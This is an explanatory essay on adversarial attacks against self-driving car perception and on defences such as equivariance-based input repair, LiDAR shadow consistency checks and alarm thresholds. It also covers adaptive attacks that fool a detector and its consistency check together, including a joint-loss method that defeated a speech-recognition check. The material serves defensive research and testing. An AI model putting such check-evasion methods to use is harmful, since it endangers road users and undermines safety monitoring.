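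Switching to a backup works best when the fault is unambiguous. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a vehicle that monitors its software using hashes, short fingerprints computed from files. It detected a malicious update within 0.03 seconds and restored the trusted version within another 0.002 seconds. In a second test, the vehicle switched to a fallback perception module after someone tampered with its software, and ten seconds later it stopped correctly at a stop sign. A hash either matches or doesn't, and the vehicle has a clean copy of the software. Switching helps less when someone puts stickers on a sign, because the vehicle has no such copy of the scene and a backup network that uses the same camera receives the same image.

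An uncertain system can pass the decision to one with more information. In Medam's design for messages between vehicles, the car has 10 milliseconds to accept, drop, quarantine or escalate each message. It sends doubtful messages to a roadside unit, which compares reports from several vehicles within another 50 milliseconds. Both steps fit within the 100 milliseconds between successive safety messages. The design favours escalation because dropping a genuine emergency-braking alert would be a safety failure. Medam reports no tests of the design.

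A car acting alone can slow down, stop or ask a person to take over. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, cite reaction times of up to 8 seconds when an automated system disengages, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 111 metres in that time. A handover might suit a lasting problem, such as an unreliable position estimate, but not an obstacle 20 metres ahead.

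### Repairing the input

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Perception through Equivariance*, try to undo the attack instead. They use a property called equivariance. If someone mirrors a street photograph, a network that marks the road, cars and people in it should produce a mirrored version of its original output. For a network F and a transformation g, undoing the transformation on the output should therefore give the original result:

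g⁻¹(F(g(x))) = F(x).

Attacks tend to break this relation. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the agreement between the two sides scored 0.694 for clean images and 0.448 for attacked ones. The repair works as follows:

1. Apply eight transformations to the image: four changes of size, two small rotations, a mirror flip and a colour change. Run the network on each version, undo the transformation on the output and measure the agreement with the original output.
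2. Adjust the pixels slightly to increase the agreement, without exceeding a fixed limit per pixel.
3. Repeat this 20 times, then use the network's output for the adjusted image.

The table gives the results on Cityscapes, scored by how well the marked regions overlap the true ones, from 0 to 100.

| Network and input | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean images | 58.29 | 37.95 |
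| Standard, ordinary attack | 1.31 | 30.76 |
| Standard, adaptive attack | 1.31 | 11.64 |
| Trained on attacks, clean images | 53.23 | 48.74 |
| Trained on attacks, ordinary attack | 26.61 | 29.65 |
| Trained on attacks, adaptive attack | 26.61 | 29.83 |

For the standard network, the repair recovers much of the score lost to an ordinary attack but lowers the score on clean images by a third. For the network trained on attacks, it raises the score under attack by about 3 points but lowers the clean score by 4.5. With a tighter limit, which let the repair change each pixel by only one brightness level out of 255, the clean score stayed the same and the score under the adaptive attack rose by only 0.4.

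The repair is also slow. In a test on another dataset, it took 1.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.016 seconds for the network alone. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 23 metres in 1.65 seconds. Mao and colleagues suggest first testing each image for an attack, which takes about 0.17 seconds, and repairing only the suspicious ones. This would also avoid the loss of accuracy on most clean images. But the test has to tell attacked images from clean ones, and on ImageNet their agreement scores were nearly identical, at 0.538 for attacked images and 0.539 for clean ones.

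The attacks changed each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels, so the results don't cover attacks that use stickers. Repair also makes the network's outputs consistent, but not necessarily correct. If a network misses a misshapen traffic cone in the original image and in every transformed version, its outputs already agree, so the method has nothing to repair.

Researchers later built the property into the network, so it needs no repair while running. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that networks designed to be equivariant to rotation and scale resisted two standard attacks on small photographs significantly better than ordinary networks, without being trained on attacks. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) found that relaxing such a constraint at run time can make the network more vulnerable to attacks that shift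 the image.

### Deleting a pedestrian or braking for a ghost

Unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision, but ignoring a real pedestrian is usually much worse. Let q be the probability that a flagged object is a ghost, B the harm from braking for a ghost and H the harm from ignoring a real object. Dropping the object has an expected harm of (1 − q)H, and keeping it has an expected harm of qB. Dropping it is therefore better only if

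q/(1 − q) > H/B.

Shadow-Catcher, which looks for missing LiDAR shadows, flagged 94% of fake objects and 6.9% of real ones. One alarm multiplies the odds that an object is fake by 0.94/0.069, or 13.6. Let H be the harm of ignoring a real object and B the harm of reacting to a fake one. If H is a thousand times B, fake objects would have to outnumber real ones by 73 to 1 before a single alarm justified dropping the object, and by 7 to 1 if H is only a hundred times B. On any ordinary road, the car should keep the flagged object in its plans and, at most, brake more gently for it.

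Hau and colleagues consider Shadow-Catcher's false alarms less serious because they come from a larger object behind the real one. The system will correctly accept the larger object, so the car would brake anyway. But if a person stands 3 metres in front of a parked lorry, a car that stops 2 metres short of the lorry has already hit the person.

### How often the alarm would sound

A false-positive rate of 6.9% applies to each object in each scan. With ten real objects in view and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a scan is

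1 − (1 − 0.069)¹⁰ = 51%.

A LiDAR that makes ten scans a second would produce about five scans with a false alarm every second.

The car could reduce false alarms by acting only when the same object fails the check in three scans in a row. If errors are independent from scan to scan, a real object has a 0.069³, or 0.03%, chance of failing all three. With ten objects, the car would get one confirmed false alarm about every 33 seconds. Requiring five failures in a row would reduce this to about one every two hours. The car would still flag 83% of ghosts after three scans and 73% after five, and it could flag some of the others later.

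But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If a van behind a pedestrian causes a false alarm, it will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Suppose a false alarm has a 90% chance of recurring in the next scan. The chance that a given object has failed three scans in a row is then 0.069 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 5.6%. With ten objects, the rule reduces the share of scans with at least one false alarm only from 51% to 44%. Adding a second check that fails for different reasons, such as one that uses a camera, would help more than repeating the same check.

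Waiting also costs distance when the alarm concerns a hidden object. Vassilev and colleagues judge perception by whether the car can still stop in time. For a speed of s kilometres per hour, a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f, the stopping distance in metres is

d = sr/3.6 + s²/(250f).

At 30 miles per hour (48.3 kilometres per hour) with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Waiting for two more scans adds 2.7 metres. That may be acceptable for an obstacle 60 metres ahead, but not for one at 27 metres. The number of failed checks a car waits for before acting should therefore depend on its distance from the obstacle.

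### Setting off the alarm on purpose

An attacker can also make a check fail deliberately, for example by adding false points to a real pedestrian's shadow. The attacker gains more from this when the car responds more drastically.

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 survey points out a similar weakness in object tracking. Apollo and Autoware make it harder to match a new detection to an existing track if the object's type has changed. This rule is reasonable because a real vehicle doesn't change type. To test how an attacker might use it, the researchers switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" in recorded data. After half a second, the tracker had discarded the car's track and started a new one, which was too short for the software to predict the car's path. The test shows only that the weakness is possible, because it used a different tracker from those in Apollo and Autoware and the researchers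 changed the labels in software.

If a car stopped after every failed check, an attacker could easily block traffic. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that strand a car by making it detect a fixed obstacle or a permanent red light. Those attacks need a believable false reading, but a crude one is enough if the car stops at any inconsistency. The car could limit this harm by driving past slowly when another sensor confirms that the road is clear, but this requires a sensor that is still reliable.

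### Attacking the detector and the check together

A defence that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences and circumvented every one, although nearly all had already been tested against some form of adaptive attack.

One of these was a consistency check for speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. In an ordinary attack the two usually differ, because the false sentence depends on the whole recording. The defence's designers had tested attacks that targeted both the recogniser and the check, but some failed even with no limit on how much the attacker could change the recording. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the test was faulty,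 since an attacker with no limit can replace the recording entirely.

Their own attack chose a false sentence and minimised

L(full recording, false sentence) + L(first part, beginning of false sentence),

where L measures how far the recogniser's output is from the desired text. They did this for three lengths of the first part at once. The attack fooled both the recogniser and the check every time. The median size of the change, measured as the largest change to any audio sample, rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

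The check added so little because both transcripts come from the same recording, and the attacker controls all of it. A check that compares a camera with a LiDAR might be harder to defeat, since an attacker who can change only the image has no way to minimise the second term. This advantage depends on which sensors the attacker can access, so a test should state what access it assumes. For a LiDAR check, the test should also specify how many points the attacker can inject, over what angle, for how many scans in a row, and whether they know the check's thresholds. Without these limits, it is hard to tell whether a detection rate would hold for a newer laser or a ghost that persists.

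The same sanity test works for physical checks. A simulated attacker who can write the entire point cloud and every image should always succeed. If the attack ever fails, the search is too weak, and its results for a limited attacker are unreliable too. The amount of searching also matters. In another of the thirteen cases, a larger step size reduced a defended network's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and more steps, repeated attempts and a different method eventually reduced it to zero. The strongest attack on Mao and colleagues' image repair used only ten steps, so the scores under adaptive attack in the table above may be too high.

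Average accuracy can also hide weaknesses. Suppose one attack fools a system on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. The system's accuracy is 50% against each attack, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image always succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) therefore recommends basing the result on the most effective attack for each image.

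Testing defences against adaptive attacks was uncommon in driving research. Shen, Wang and colleagues collected 53 papers published up to 2021 and found eight that proposed effective defences. Six of the nine defence methods in these papers were consistency checks. Only three of the eight papers reported testing against any adaptive attack.

### From a fooled frame to a missed stop line

Shen, Wang and colleagues also found that only 25% of the attack and defence evaluations measured the effect on a vehicle's driving. For attacks on camera object detection, the figure was 7%. Earlier surveys had found comparable tests in all the attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition.

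*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters for stop signs. The researchers printed full-size signs with published attack patterns and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, along the path a car would take. They used the detection rate at each distance to set how often a simulated car detected the sign. The car had an ordinary object tracker, Apollo's route planner and standard control software. In ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour, no attack made the car cross the stop line, although the attacks' average success rates against the detectors alone were as high as 71%.

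The 71% is misleading. It is the share of frames in which the YOLOv2 detector missed the sign, averaged over nine distance ranges. But YOLOv2 never detected even a clean sign beyond 20 metres, so the same calculation would give one a "success rate" of 66% with no attack on it.

The other attacks failed in the simulated car mainly because they worked at the wrong distances. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One pattern hid the sign well from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector found it in 90% of frames, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake. The team then designed patterns for the distances that matter to a moving car, and the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose by around 70 percentage points. Whole-vehicle tests can therefore reveal how to make an attack more effective, as well as show that it is harmless.

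The simulation dropped detections at random within each distance range. On a real road, a bad angle or reflection may hide a sign for many frames in a row, and trackers handle such gaps less well than scattered misses. The zero result may therefore understate the danger of the original patterns. Three failures in a row are weaker evidence than they seem for the same reason, because failures in consecutive frames may share a cause.

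In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found similar gaps between tests and driving. Studies of attacks on path prediction generally showed success in isolated frames, and one found it much harder to sustain the error over six frames. Most work on misread signs used stop signs, where the consequence is obvious. Errors that affect planning indirectly, such as a late detection, caused braking or collisions only in carefully designed situations. Timing can also cause errors when every reading is genuine. In the team's demonstration, delaying the LiDAR data by one second made a camera-LiDAR network miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

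The survey traces such effects by drawing each attack as a graph that runs from the false signal through each software error to the physical result and lists the conditions for every step. This helps to find steps that a study assumed without testing. But the graphs contain judgements rather than measured probabilities, and only 8 of the 15 experts who reviewed them were satisfied with how they represent uncertainty. The survey also leaves out cars in which one network does everything from sensing to steering.

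Even a whole-vehicle score depends on how it weights the two errors. The driving score that Sahu and colleagues used multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that hits a pedestrian and then completes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops permanently halfway because of a false alarm. A test of a consistency check should report collisions and needless stops separately, and should include many hours of normal driving with the car's response to failed checks switched on.

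### Checks in deployed cars

Manufacturers publish little about their perception software, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a car on sale runs consistency checks. The sign memory in some commercial cars is not a consistency check. More is known about open-source platforms such as Apollo. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo smooths the paths of tracked objects before predicting where they will go, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. This blocks one published attack, in which small errors in a parked car's position make the system wrongly predict that the car will pull out. Apollo also limits its use of the neural network that researchers had attacked to cases where an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Its designers added these features to cope with ordinary noise, but they also protect the car without any explicit security check.

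Regulation doesn't fill this gap in public knowledge. UN Regulation 155, which applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, requires manufacturers to operate an approved cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and take measures to detect and prevent attacks. ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for managing such risks over a vehicle's life, doesn't prescribe particular technologies. Neither document requires a manufacturer to compare LiDAR data with camera data or sets a maximum false-alarm rate. A manufacturer could use a consistency check as one of its measures against sensor spoofing, but approval alone doesn't show that a car has one.
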